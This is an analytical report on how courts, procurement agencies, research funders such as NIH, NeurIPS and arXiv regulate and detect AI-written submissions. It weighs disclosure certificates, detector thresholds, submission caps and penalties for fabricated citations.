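Courts tend to impose heavier penalties for evasion. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, someone had deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law they were cited to support. The court called this a coverup, and the case cost the lawyers' side about $110,000, the highest figure in Vaquill's count. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It wrote that a lesser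 sanction might have been enough if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first corrected the filing.

A false citation is enough for courts to do all this, so they don't need to establish how the document was written. In 466 of the 587 lawyers' entries, the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

A lawyer who has AI write a brief and then checks the citations is therefore very unlikely to appear in the database, whatever the local rule. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints. It flagged AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Their full data cover about 4.6 million cases over about 21 years, or more than 200,000 a year. If the 18% held for a full year, nearly 40,000 new federal complaints would contain AI text, compared with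 1,492 American entries in the database from all courts and all years. Most of those complaints would probably break no rule, since many courts have none against AI. But the gap is so large that no one can use the database to estimate how often lawyers ignore the rules that do exist.

AI text may be even more common in state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the 2026 complaints that Stanford researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. That estimate depends heavily on method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

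The number of invented citations seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Fewer invented citations would make filings more accurate, but would also make disclosure rules harder to enforce, because these citations have been the main way of noticing undisclosed AI.

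### Rule 11 and the case for a certificate

Opponents of special AI rules argue that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covers the problem. A lawyer or party who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have, or will likely have, evidence behind them. A filing that cites an invented case fails that test whether a chatbot or a clerk invented it. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, which analyzes a New York bill, lists lawyers' professional duties to understand the technology they use, to supervise it, and to correct false statements to a court.

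Supporters of certificates usually reply that Rule 11 takes effect too late, because a judge applies it after somebody has wasted hours looking for a case that does not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) also describes sanctions as unevenly applied. A certificate makes the filer think about AI before filing, and the judge and the other side can use it to decide what to check more closely.

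*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, suggests that a signature or certificate does little to prevent errors when the signer relies on someone else's check. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the citations himself. The brief cited real cases but included some fake quotations. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

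The judge fined the lawyer $2,500 under the state's version of Rule 11 because he had signed the filing, and did not fine the firm. Having to sign had not made him read the cases. He might well have signed a certificate too, honestly believing that his colleagues had checked them.

For lawyers, the opponents of certificates have the better argument, at least where the worry is accuracy. A certificate repeats a duty lawyers already have, and adds only a statement about whether AI wrote the text, which an enforcer can rarely prove. Certificates make more sense for people who have already filed false citations, because they are the most likely to need a reminder, and limiting the requirement to them spares everyone else the paperwork. The Ninth Circuit took this approach in *Lnu*, where it required certificates from the lawyers' firm for two years.

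### People without lawyers

The reminder is easier to justify for people who represent themselves, because many of them do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, about 59%. They usually lack the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations. Free websites can show whether many cases exist, but judging whether a case supports an argument takes some legal training.

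New York's model rule gives people without lawyers the same duty of review as lawyers and exposes them to the same sanctions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) criticizes this for placing the burden on the parties least able to bear it. The duty is hard to relax, though, because the other side has to answer an invented case no matter who cites it. A federal magistrate judge in New York said in 2025 that fake citations are "no more acceptable" from a person without a lawyer than from a lawyer.

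Judges have mostly softened the penalty. Many first offenders get a warning, and some fines are as low as $100. But in May 2026 a Florida appeals court barred one litigant from filing anything further except through a lawyer, which could end the case for someone who can't afford one.

AI has probably brought more self-represented people to court. Shah and Levy found that the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, long steady at around 11%, reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By mid-2025, these cases were also producing more than twice as many docket entries per court in their first 180 days as they had before capable AI models. The study can't prove that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark cited for the study's AI-text detector did not include legal text. However, the detector wrongly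 flagged only one of about 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which suggests that false alarms were rare in this sample.

The new litigants do not seem to be winning more often. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that courts were more likely to dismiss complaints with signs of AI drafting, and that those cases ended at earlier stages. First-time filers wrote a disproportionate share of these complaints, so inexperience may explain part of the difference. If AI were banned, these litigants would still lack lawyers, and some would go back to filing complaints that a judge could barely follow.

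In September 2025, in *Stern v. Molina*, New York bankruptcy judge Louis Scarcella tried a more practical remedy after a self-represented party cited fake cases in a filing. He imposed no fine, but ordered that every future filing include a sworn statement that its author had verified each authority. The author also had to keep a complete, legible copy of each authority until the proceedings closed, a requirement that exposes invented cases because there is no copy to find.

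## Bids for public contracts and applications for research grants

Public buyers seldom forbid AI-written bids. Guidance in Britain and the United States generally allows them and suggests asking bidders whether they used AI, though a few American tenders ban them. Authorship matters less here than in testimony, because a buyer mainly wants to know whether a company can do the work at the stated price, and companies have long paid professional writers to write their bids. Research funders have more reason to care about authorship, because they are partly paying for the applicant's ideas. Since September 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has refused to consider applications that AI substantially developed.

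### The British model question

*PPN 017* (2025), a UK government policy note for central government departments and their agencies, has applied since 24 February 2025. It says that suppliers' use of AI "is not prohibited" and compares it to hiring a bid writer. Buyers may ask about AI use, and the note includes a model question that begins "Have you used AI or machine learning tools", gives language models as an example, and covers help with any part of the bid. The bidder ticks yes or no, gives details, and confirms that someone has checked any AI-generated answers for accuracy.

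The question is labelled "For Information Only (Not Scored)", and buyers should not consider the answer when they assess the bid. But a bidder who ticks "yes" may still face more checks. The note advises that AI-written bids may call for extra inquiries, such as site visits, clarification questions or presentations, to establish that the supplier can do what the bid describes. It also advises buyers to expect more bids and perhaps to allow more time for them.

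A separate model question asks whether the supplier will use AI to deliver the contract. Many "AI disclosure" rules in procurement concern this use of AI, not who wrote the bid. For example, *Solicitations*, from California's Department of General Services, warns bidders that the state may disqualify them for failing to report generative AI in what they would supply.

In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticized nearly identical wording in the 2024 version of the British note. His main objection is that buyers may treat bidders unequally if they check AI-written bids more closely than others, since they have no reason to take any bidder at its word. He also finds the comparison with bid writers unconvincing. The note has no question about bid writers, who may themselves use AI without telling the client. Bidders also have a reason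 to deny using AI if admitting it brings more scrutiny.

Sanchez-Graells's alternative is a responsibility rule. Buyers would ask every bidder to confirm that the bid is correct and reflects what they will deliver, and would use their existing powers against bidders who negligently mislead them.

Suppose two caterers bid to run a school kitchen, and both claim they can serve 900 meals a day. One used ChatGPT to draft its bid and ticks "yes" when asked about AI use. The other ticks "no" in good faith, because it doesn't know that the bid writer it hired also used ChatGPT. If the buyer visits only the first caterer's kitchen, it may catch a false claim there and miss the same false claim from the second. The criticism is right in this case, because the buyer needs to know whether each caterer can serve the meals and can't learn that from the answer about AI use.

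The criticism is weaker if it means that AI use doesn't affect the risk of error. A chatbot may falsely write that the caterer holds a food safety certificate, and nobody at the company may notice. A human bid writer is less likely to invent one. The note asks only for checks in proportion to any extra risk, and a buyer with twenty bids and time for three site visits has to choose which bidders to visit. But the tick is a poor way to choose, because it identifies only bidders who know they used AI and are willing to admit it. The buyer would do better to check the claims the contract most depends on.

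Scottish guidance is closer to what Sanchez-Graells wants. Supplier Journey's *What Do Bidders Need to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* tells bidders that they remain responsible for the accuracy of their bids, whether they write them in-house or with outside help. It includes a chatbot's draft bid for a catering contract, with the placeholder "[Your Company Name]" still in it. The draft is full of commitments to equality and fair work, but has "no substantive detail" on how the company would provide the service. A buyer could mark the bid down for that without knowing who wrote it.

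### American guidance and tenders that forbid AI

The U.S. government has no general rule on AI-written bids. In May 2026, a Department of Commerce team that advises on purchasing published the *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, a set of suggestions for other agencies, with a disclaimer that they were only the team's opinion. The framework is largely a response to the number of bad bids. Agencies increasingly run competitions in phases and often ask for only a short written answer in the first phase. This makes it easier for new companies to compete, but with AI such an answer takes almost no effort to write. The framework cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies reported 40% more proposals, with nearly 90% "of them" failing to meet the requirements. It does not name the agencies, and "them" could mean all the proposals or only the additional ones.

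The problem seems to have continued. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that a Transportation Department official had described a government-wide effort against AI-generated responses to market research, the stage at which an agency asks companies what they could supply.

The Commerce team also worries that evaluators cannot judge a bidder's expertise from a text of unknown origin. Its suggested clause requires bidders to disclose whether AI drafted or prepared any part of a proposal, including the pricing. If it did, they must name the tool and describe what it did and how people checked the result. An agency may exclude a bidder who does not disclose this.

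The disclosure clause may help evaluators decide what to ask, but it won't do much to reduce the number of bids, because a company that can generate a hundred bids overnight can generate the disclosures too.

The guidance tells agencies to decide in advance whether they will "consider AI detection" and to announce this in the tender. The suggested clause lets them use detectors, "preferably agency approved", but doesn't set a threshold score. Because the clause allows AI writing, a high score would matter only if the bidder had denied or understated its AI use.

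The team also recommends oral presentations, briefings and technical demonstrations, in which a bidder must show its expertise directly. These take evaluators' time, so they are more practical once an agency has reduced the number of bidders. A sample clause in the accompanying *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR) Appendix* (2026) limits interviews to bidders whom the agency suspects of relying on AI, and to 30 minutes each.

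The appendix lists its samples from permissive to prohibitive, and several come from real tenders. In one, NASA asks bidders to identify any consultants, subcontractors or generative AI "used in writing this proposal". This request avoids one of Sanchez-Graells's objections because it treats hired writers and software alike.

Two of the real tenders contain no-AI rules. In one, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) required a clear statement that AI had not generated the response's contents, and firms that failed to provide it would be "ineligible for evaluation and award." The other, also from the Commerce Department, asked for 500-word narratives and made bidders certify that they had written them "without the assistance of AI technologies." The same clause begins with the much weaker statement that AI use is "expressly discouraged." The clause covers AI-assisted writing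 tools as well as chatbots, so a bidder who had accepted a rewording from a word processor might not be able to certify honestly.

Another sample, which names no agency, would let the government generate its own AI answers and remove any proposal that is "subjectively similar" to them. This could easily exclude honest bidders, since people and chatbots often give similar answers to routine questions on topics such as quality control.

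A ban is easiest to justify for descriptions of past work, which one sample rule requires staff "with direct knowledge of the work performed" to write. An account by the engineer who ran a project can reveal what the company learned from it, much as a police report can reveal an officer's reasoning. The same reasoning does not apply to standard statements about insurance or equal opportunities, which many companies were already copying from one bid to the next.

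### Buyers who use AI to read bids

Buyers have begun to use AI as well. In a 2026 tender reproduced in the appendix, U.S. Special Operations Command told bidders it might use AI to summarize proposals, check whether they met the requirements, and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make all final judgments. The Command described the software as "an output-only system" and said that the government does not save the report data the software generates.

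In *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, Burr & Forman objects that a losing bidder has no way to test whether AI software misread its proposal. In a protest decided in January 2026, Salient CRGT alleged that an agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The company abandoned the argument, apparently because it had no evidence.

In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm, a partner at the same law firm, which represents contractors, makes the broader complaint that the government expects contractors to disclose their use of AI but rarely discloses its own. Under 2025 memos from the White House budget office, civilian agencies must tell bidders when AI output will be a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Timm found only a handful of tenders warning that AI might evaluate bids, all from defense agencies, which the memos exempt.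 In their 2026 inventories, civilian agencies listed more than 50 AI uses in procurement or administration and labeled only one "high-impact". The government's central purchasing agency has proposed new disclosure duties for contractors that use AI in their work, but no matching duty for itself.

The complaint is strongest on record-keeping. A bidder who doubts the evaluation has to rely on the records the agency kept, whereas an agency can interview a bidder whose bid it doubts. Federal procurement rules require evaluators to exercise and document their own judgment, and an agency that deletes an AI report may be deleting evidence of whether they did.

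Timm is less convincing in claiming that evaluating bids with AI is undoubtedly "high-impact". Software is probably the principal basis for the decision if it marks a proposal non-compliant so that nobody reads it, but not obviously so if it summarizes the proposal for someone who then reads it. As of July 2026, no bid protest had produced a ruling on the question.

A network of British academics used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, funded the call.

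### The NIH rule

NIH (2025) announced its policy in July 2025 for applications due on or after 25 September of that year. The policy consists of a rule on authorship and a cap on the number of applications.

Under the authorship rule, NIH does not accept an application as the applicants' original ideas if the application, or any section of it, is "substantially developed by AI". NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) adds that the agency will not consider such applications. Applicants may use AI for "limited aspects" of an application, but the policy does not define "substantially". In a May reminder, NIH (2026) said that researchers can use AI to edit or polish text, so the rule roughly limits AI to polishing.

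The reminder also encourages applicants to describe how they used AI. NASA's research program does the same, and asks applicants to cite the AI tool, its version and the date. It doesn't forbid AI drafting. At NIH, an applicant who disclosed that AI had drafted a whole section would be admitting to a violation.

If NIH discovers the AI use after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity as possible misconduct. It may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the grant. NIH said it would keep using "the latest technology" to detect AI text, but didn't name a detector. Some universities have added their own declarations. At the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires researchers to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section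 of it.

The NIH cap limits each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications per calendar year. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, but training and conference grants are exempt. NIH adopted the cap after finding evidence that AI had let investigators submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round.

A researcher can still join any number of other applications as a co-investigator, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). A large laboratory could therefore submit more than six applications by naming different leaders, although each application would count toward its leader's own limit.

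### Whether the cap does more than the authorship rule

The cap is much easier to enforce, because NIH only has to count applications. An investigator who sent 40 applications in one round cannot do so again under the same name. But NIH reported that only 1.3% of applicants in 2024 submitted more than the limit of six.

The cap might do little to reduce the total number of applications. In a group of 1,000 investigators, for example, suppose 13 would each have sent ten applications. The cap would remove four from each of them, or 52 altogether. If one in ten of the other 987 sent one extra application, that would add about 99, and the total would rise.

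The total number of applications has risen. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the review round that ended in May 2026. By September, the agency already had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with small-business applications still to come. Reviewers will discuss only 30–35% of applications at most meetings, down from the usual half or so, and applicants will no longer get a written summary of the discussion. NIH introduced these cuts to clear a backlog from the 2025 government shutdown, then kept them because so many applications were arriving.

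Besides AI, resubmissions are another likely cause. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, a post on a blog about biomedical research careers, notes that success rates fell from about 20% to 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, and that applicants resubmitted many well-rated proposals. The cap may have held down the total number of applications, but reviewers are still overloaded.

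There is even less sign that the authorship rule has changed anything. The May 2026 reminder doesn't give the number of applications refused under it. Before the rule, researchers who used AI seem to have done well at NIH. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4,100 NIH applications from two large universities, including those that failed, and uses word patterns in the abstracts to estimate how much of each one AI had modified. Among applications by the same investigator, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher. The paper reports no such link at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which encourages disclosure and holds investigators responsible for accuracy and originality.

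At both agencies, applications with more AI involvement were also more similar to recently funded projects. To check whether only the wording had changed, the researchers had AI rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewrites scored almost the same for distinctiveness as the originals, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more conventional. This gives some support to NIH's concern about originality. However, investigators may use AI more for their safer projects, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused either result.

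*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) includes data from after the rule took effect. It measures how often 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse appeared in more than 220,000 abstracts of funded grants. By 2026, their frequency had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI. At NIH it was still rising, the opposite of what a successful authorship rule should produce.

But many grants awarded in early 2026 were applied for before the rule. The rule also allows applicants to polish their text with AI, which can add the same words as the drafting it forbids. Newer models may also use fewer of these words. Naser himself warns that the count is too unstable to use as evidence for policy.

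On this evidence, the cap is more effective, because it has at least ended the most extreme behavior. But it doesn't promote originality, since an investigator could submit six applications written entirely by AI and still comply.

### What a ban would cost small bidders

The British note lists, as one benefit of AI, that suppliers can bid for more public contracts. The Scottish guidance similarly says that AI can help businesses bid when they would previously have put their resources elsewhere. This matters most to small companies, because a bid for a small contract can take nearly as long to write as a bid for a large one, and the owner often has to write it after work.

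Suppose AI cuts the time a five-person catering company needs to write a bid from 30 hours to 10. The company can then bid for three contracts in the time it used to spend on one, and a ban on AI would take it back to one. A national caterer would lose some time too, but it would still have its own team of professional bid writers. A ban on AI that allows professional bid writers therefore favors companies that can afford them, just as the New South Wales rule on affidavits favors witnesses who can afford a solicitor.

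The gain is probably smaller than this arithmetic implies. Large companies use AI too, and if every caterer submits three times as many bids, each bid is less likely to win. Neither the British nor the Scottish guidance includes figures showing whether small companies have won more work. Still, the public benefits if even one more capable company competes for a contract.

A cap on submissions like NIH's would hardly affect a small company, but it wouldn't help buyers much either. A company normally submits one bid per contract, so the number of bids grows because more companies are bidding. Presentations suit a small company better in one way, because the owner who answers the questions will often be the person who does the work. They also take the owner away from other work for a day, which is easier to justify when the company is one of three on a shortlist than when it is one of sixty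 bidders.

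## Papers submitted to NeurIPS and arXiv

In June 2026, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers without review because it judged that AI had written too much of them. NeurIPS named the detector it used and published the thresholds and tests behind its decisions, while NIH enforces a similar rule without naming its detector. A month earlier, arXiv, a website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review, had chosen instead to let authors write with AI but ban them for a year if they leave clear signs that they did not check the result.

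### The rule for position papers

In its call for position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS (2026) allowed authors to use AI in their research, but only to polish the text when writing the paper. Authors had to state whether and how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. Reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI. The main part of the conference had a different policy.

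The chairs of the track mainly wanted to stop authors from passing work on to reviewers. They wrote that AI text is often slick but can differ greatly from what its authors meant, and that submitting it "externalises the cost of verifying that work". For example, an author might save two hours by not checking an AI draft, and four reviewers might then each spend an extra hour trying to work out what it means. The chairs thought this extra work needed a matching benefit to the field, and they saw none in having AI write the final version of an argument.

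Reviewers' time was already short. NeurIPS (2026) said in March that about 35% of reviewers had been unresponsive in 2025, the track's first year. The missing reviews delayed decisions so much that some authors missed deadlines for submitting their rejected papers elsewhere.

### What the detector found

With Pangram's default windows, 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%, meaning Pangram flagged every window. The chairs found this surprisingly high. Audits had put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and it had flagged only 1% of the papers accepted by ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. So the chairs also ran it on papers from comparable venues.

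| Papers | Scored 100% | Scored 90% or more | Scored 50% or more | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |

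(The comparison counts 971 position papers for 2026, two more than the chairs' other figures.)

Many papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, read like position papers. Those from 2022 predate ChatGPT, so a high score for any of them would have been a mistake, and Pangram made none. At the audited rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one paper in a track of this size. The FAccT papers alone can't confirm a rate that low, because zero mistakes in 159 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which would mean about 18 wrongly flagged papers in the track.

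The 2025 FAccT papers and the ICLR papers had already been accepted, so they are a poor comparison for unreviewed submissions. The datasets track is a fairer comparison, and only 2.1% of its 2026 submissions scored 100%. Position papers may be easier to generate, because they need no experiment or data. The new rule doesn't seem to have deterred many authors. The share of position papers scoring 50% or more rose from 28.5% to 70.5% in the year NeurIPS introduced the rule, although it might have risen further without the rule.

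Because a few AI sentences may be enough to get a 300-word window flagged, the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 and about 50 words. Smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to analyze. On ten "position papers" ChatGPT had generated, the average score was 100% with the default windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 61.8% with 50-word windows.

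The chairs settled on a 100-word window. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2%. The most quoted number in the case, 28.2%, is largely a product of the window size. But the share scoring 50% or more only fell from 70.5% to 62.3%, so the finding that AI text was common in most of the papers depends much less on the window size.

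### Tests on ten passages

The rule allowed some AI editing, so the chairs also had to check whether permitted editing would raise a paper's score. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and used OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to try 12 ways of involving AI.

They classed proofreading and light copy-editing as clearly permissible. Heavy line editing, reorganizing an argument, translation, and revision by a person and an AI in turns were "borderline permissible". Changing the argument, generating the passage from a one-sentence plan, and generating a passage that a person then lightly edited were clearly impermissible. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses but none of the permissible ones, even where the wording had changed substantially. When GPT 5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged the result if the AI wrote 20% or less of it.

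Ten passages is a very small sample. If Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of all lightly edited passages, it would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. One wrong flag isn't enough to reject a paper, and most of the rejected papers had at least 80% of their windows flagged. Even a detector that was wrong a quarter of the time would almost never flag that much of an honest author's paper if its mistakes were random. But an author who polishes every paragraph with the same program, in the same style, could trigger the same mistake throughout the paper, and testing ten passages edited by one model can't rule this out.

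The rule was also unclear in borderline cases. If an author wrote a paper in Portuguese and had AI translate it, the translation changed every word but added no ideas. When papers were due in May, it was unclear whether that counted as a "peripheral" change. The chairs published their classification on 2 June, almost four weeks after the deadline.

### How 178 papers were rejected

The chairs combined the scores with what they knew about the authors:

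| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another paper rejected without review | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The author denied using AI or did not declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence |

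The chairs said they chose these thresholds to minimize false positives. The highest is lenient, since three of the ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below 90% with 100-word windows.

If 62.3% of the submissions scored 50% or more, about 605 papers had at least half their windows flagged. The chairs acted on 301, so around 300 went on to review, apparently because their authors had declared some use of AI and the papers scored below 80%.

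The table's first row is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. If 12.7% of submissions scored 90% or more, there should be about 123 of them, but the row has only 77, and the chairs don't explain the difference. The other 46 may be in the second row, since they would also meet its threshold. If so, only 33 papers lost the chance to supply evidence because of their authors' other submissions.

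### Drafts from before and after AI

The authors of the 123 papers had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS asked them for a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history, in which they had to mark three points:

1. a draft from before any AI use, with the substance of the paper already in place
2. the draft straight after the most substantive AI edits
3. the paper as submitted.

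They then had to show that the AI edits had added no new substantive content, and that people had edited the text afterwards, as proof that they had checked it. The chairs said they might accept a well-argued equivalent.

Authors whose drafts showed heavy AI rewording could apparently pass this test as long as the ideas were theirs, although the rule allowed only minor changes. But an author who read the AI's edits carefully and found nothing to correct would have no later edits to show. An author who had used no AI would have no second draft to mark, and would have to rely on the chairs accepting other evidence.

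The call for papers told authors to declare their AI use but did not ask them to keep drafts. Anyone who wrote offline and saved over the old file would have learned too late that they needed the earlier draft. The chairs expect this kind of audit trail to become the default in future years. That would be fairer if the conference announced it in advance.

NeurIPS does not seem to have published how the 123 cases ended. Its June newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) repeated the original figures, and its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026), sent after the date set for final decisions, does not mention them. The outcomes would be a much better test of the detector than ten passages. A score between 80% and 90% would be weak evidence if authors in most of the 123 cases had produced convincing drafts. It would look strong if nearly all of them had withdrawn, though some honest authors might withdraw because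 they had kept no drafts.

### Objections and the chairs' replies

Authors could not appeal the 178 rejections "under standard circumstances". An innocent author with a score of 95% might have had as good a version history as an author with 85%, but only the author with 85% was invited to send one. The chairs replied that people who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same as people who break the rule, and that the research community should not have to bear the burden of telling them apart. Authors who use AI extensively should keep records of how they worked.

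That is a reasonable response to someone who chose to use AI extensively under a rule against it, but not to an author who used none and whom the detector misjudged. There are probably few such authors, so reading their drafts would have taken little work, and the chairs were already preparing to read up to 123 sets.

The rejections of the 22 papers that scored 50% or more are harder to defend. If two papers each score 60%, and one author declared that AI corrected the grammar while the other declared that no AI was involved, the first paper goes to review and the chairs reject the second without appeal. The second author's denial is no evidence that AI wrote the text, since honest authors who used no AI would make the same statement. The denial counts against the author only if it was a lie, and the chairs' reason for thinking so was the score, which they had not considered high enough to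 reject the first paper. An appeal would have been most useful to this group. In its favor, the policy rewards authors for disclosing AI use, whereas the witnesses in *Godwin v Godwin* lost credibility by doing so.

According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, a rejected researcher ran papers by the track's chairs through the Pangram detector and got scores between 24% and 69%. The researcher accepted that the scores did not necessarily mean AI had written the papers, but complained that nobody had calibrated the detector by establishing how often a given score is right for papers like these. None of the chairs' papers reached 80%, and the chairs may have used AI on them under rules that allowed it, which makes the test less damaging. But a score of 69% would have been enough to reject a paper whose author had denied using AI.

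### arXiv's penalty for unchecked text

arXiv first tried to limit AI text by restricting the kinds of paper most likely to contain it. In October 2025, it stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, and blamed AI-generated submissions. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning on titles and abstracts. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of the computer science papers in the restricted categories and 23.3% of the others, so arXiv was right about where AI text was most common. But the other papers are so much more numerous that, by the researchers' estimate, they include almost six times as many AI-generated ones. The restriction could also remove about half of all papers on computers and society, compared with roughly 3% in computer vision.

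In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty, applying to any kind of paper, for submitting AI output that the authors evidently did not check. Authors may still draft with AI, but under arXiv's existing policy they are responsible for everything they submit "irrespective of how the contents are generated" (The Next Web, 2026).

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that a penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a work that does not exist or a chatbot's remark left in the text. The remark might be an offer to change a summary, or a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers from the experiments. A moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it. arXiv then bans the author for a year, but the author can appeal. After the ban, arXiv will take the author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed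 venue has already accepted them.

A researcher who has AI write an entire paper from an outline, then checks every sentence and reference, breaks the NeurIPS rule but complies with arXiv's. If a researcher instead writes every sentence alone but lets a chatbot fill in the bibliography, with two invented entries, the paper would probably score near zero on Pangram, but the researcher could be banned from arXiv for a year.

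The arXiv penalty is far heavier than the loss of one conference paper, so it is right that arXiv requires better evidence and lets everyone appeal. A leftover note about filling in the real numbers is stronger evidence than an invented reference, because it shows that nobody read that page, and perhaps that there was no experiment. An invented reference shows only that nobody looked it up. Dietterich argues that either one means "we can't trust anything in the paper", but an invented reference is weak support for so broad a conclusion.

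### Whether arXiv can police it

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) collected reactions from specialists in research integrity. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban as a measure against paper mills (businesses that produce papers for sale), but said the field has many rules and few ways to enforce them.

Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could apply the ban widely, citing an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear there every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, the risk of punishment would be too small to change anyone's behavior.

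arXiv relies on volunteer moderators and received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, about twice as many as in a typical month of 2020. The Next Web reports a study of biomedical papers in which one in 277 from the first weeks of 2026 contained at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. At that rate, arXiv would get about 108 such papers a month. This is a rough estimate because the fields differ, but that many cases, with appeals, would be a lot of work for volunteers. Software could find many of the fabricated references by searching a database for their titles, but a person would still have to decide whether an entry was invented or is a badly garbled version of a real one.

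The biomedical study also found fabricated references in peer-reviewed papers. Acceptance by a peer-reviewed venue, which arXiv requires of authors returning from a ban, therefore does not guarantee that anyone has checked their references.

### AI scores and acceptance at one workshop

Neither rule would be worth much trouble if reviewers could easily pick out the good papers anyway. A workshop at ICML 2026 on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, provides some evidence on whether they can. Its organizers ran all the submissions and reviews through Pangram, following the method NeurIPS had used. Submissions grew from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%.

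Papers that did better in review tended to contain less AI text. More than 90% of spotlights, the workshop's top tier, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated. Rejected papers had the most flagged text, and heavily AI-generated papers were accepted much less often than papers that read as human-written.

This result is partly circular, because before review began the organizers used Pangram scores to help choose which abstracts to read closely for early rejection. But they rejected only 59 of the 801 early, and only when a person found the abstract incomprehensible or the references egregiously fabricated. These rejections can't explain why spotlights contained less AI text than other accepted papers. Solo authors and people who submitted several papers had higher Pangram scores on average, so inexperience or haste may account for some of the gap. Reviewers may also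 mark papers down for sounding like a chatbot.

The organizers' experience is better evidence for the NeurIPS chairs' argument about the burden on reviewers than the acceptance rates are. Although the organizers are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Reviewers complained about the time they spent on such papers, which they had to read even if they ended up rejecting most of them.

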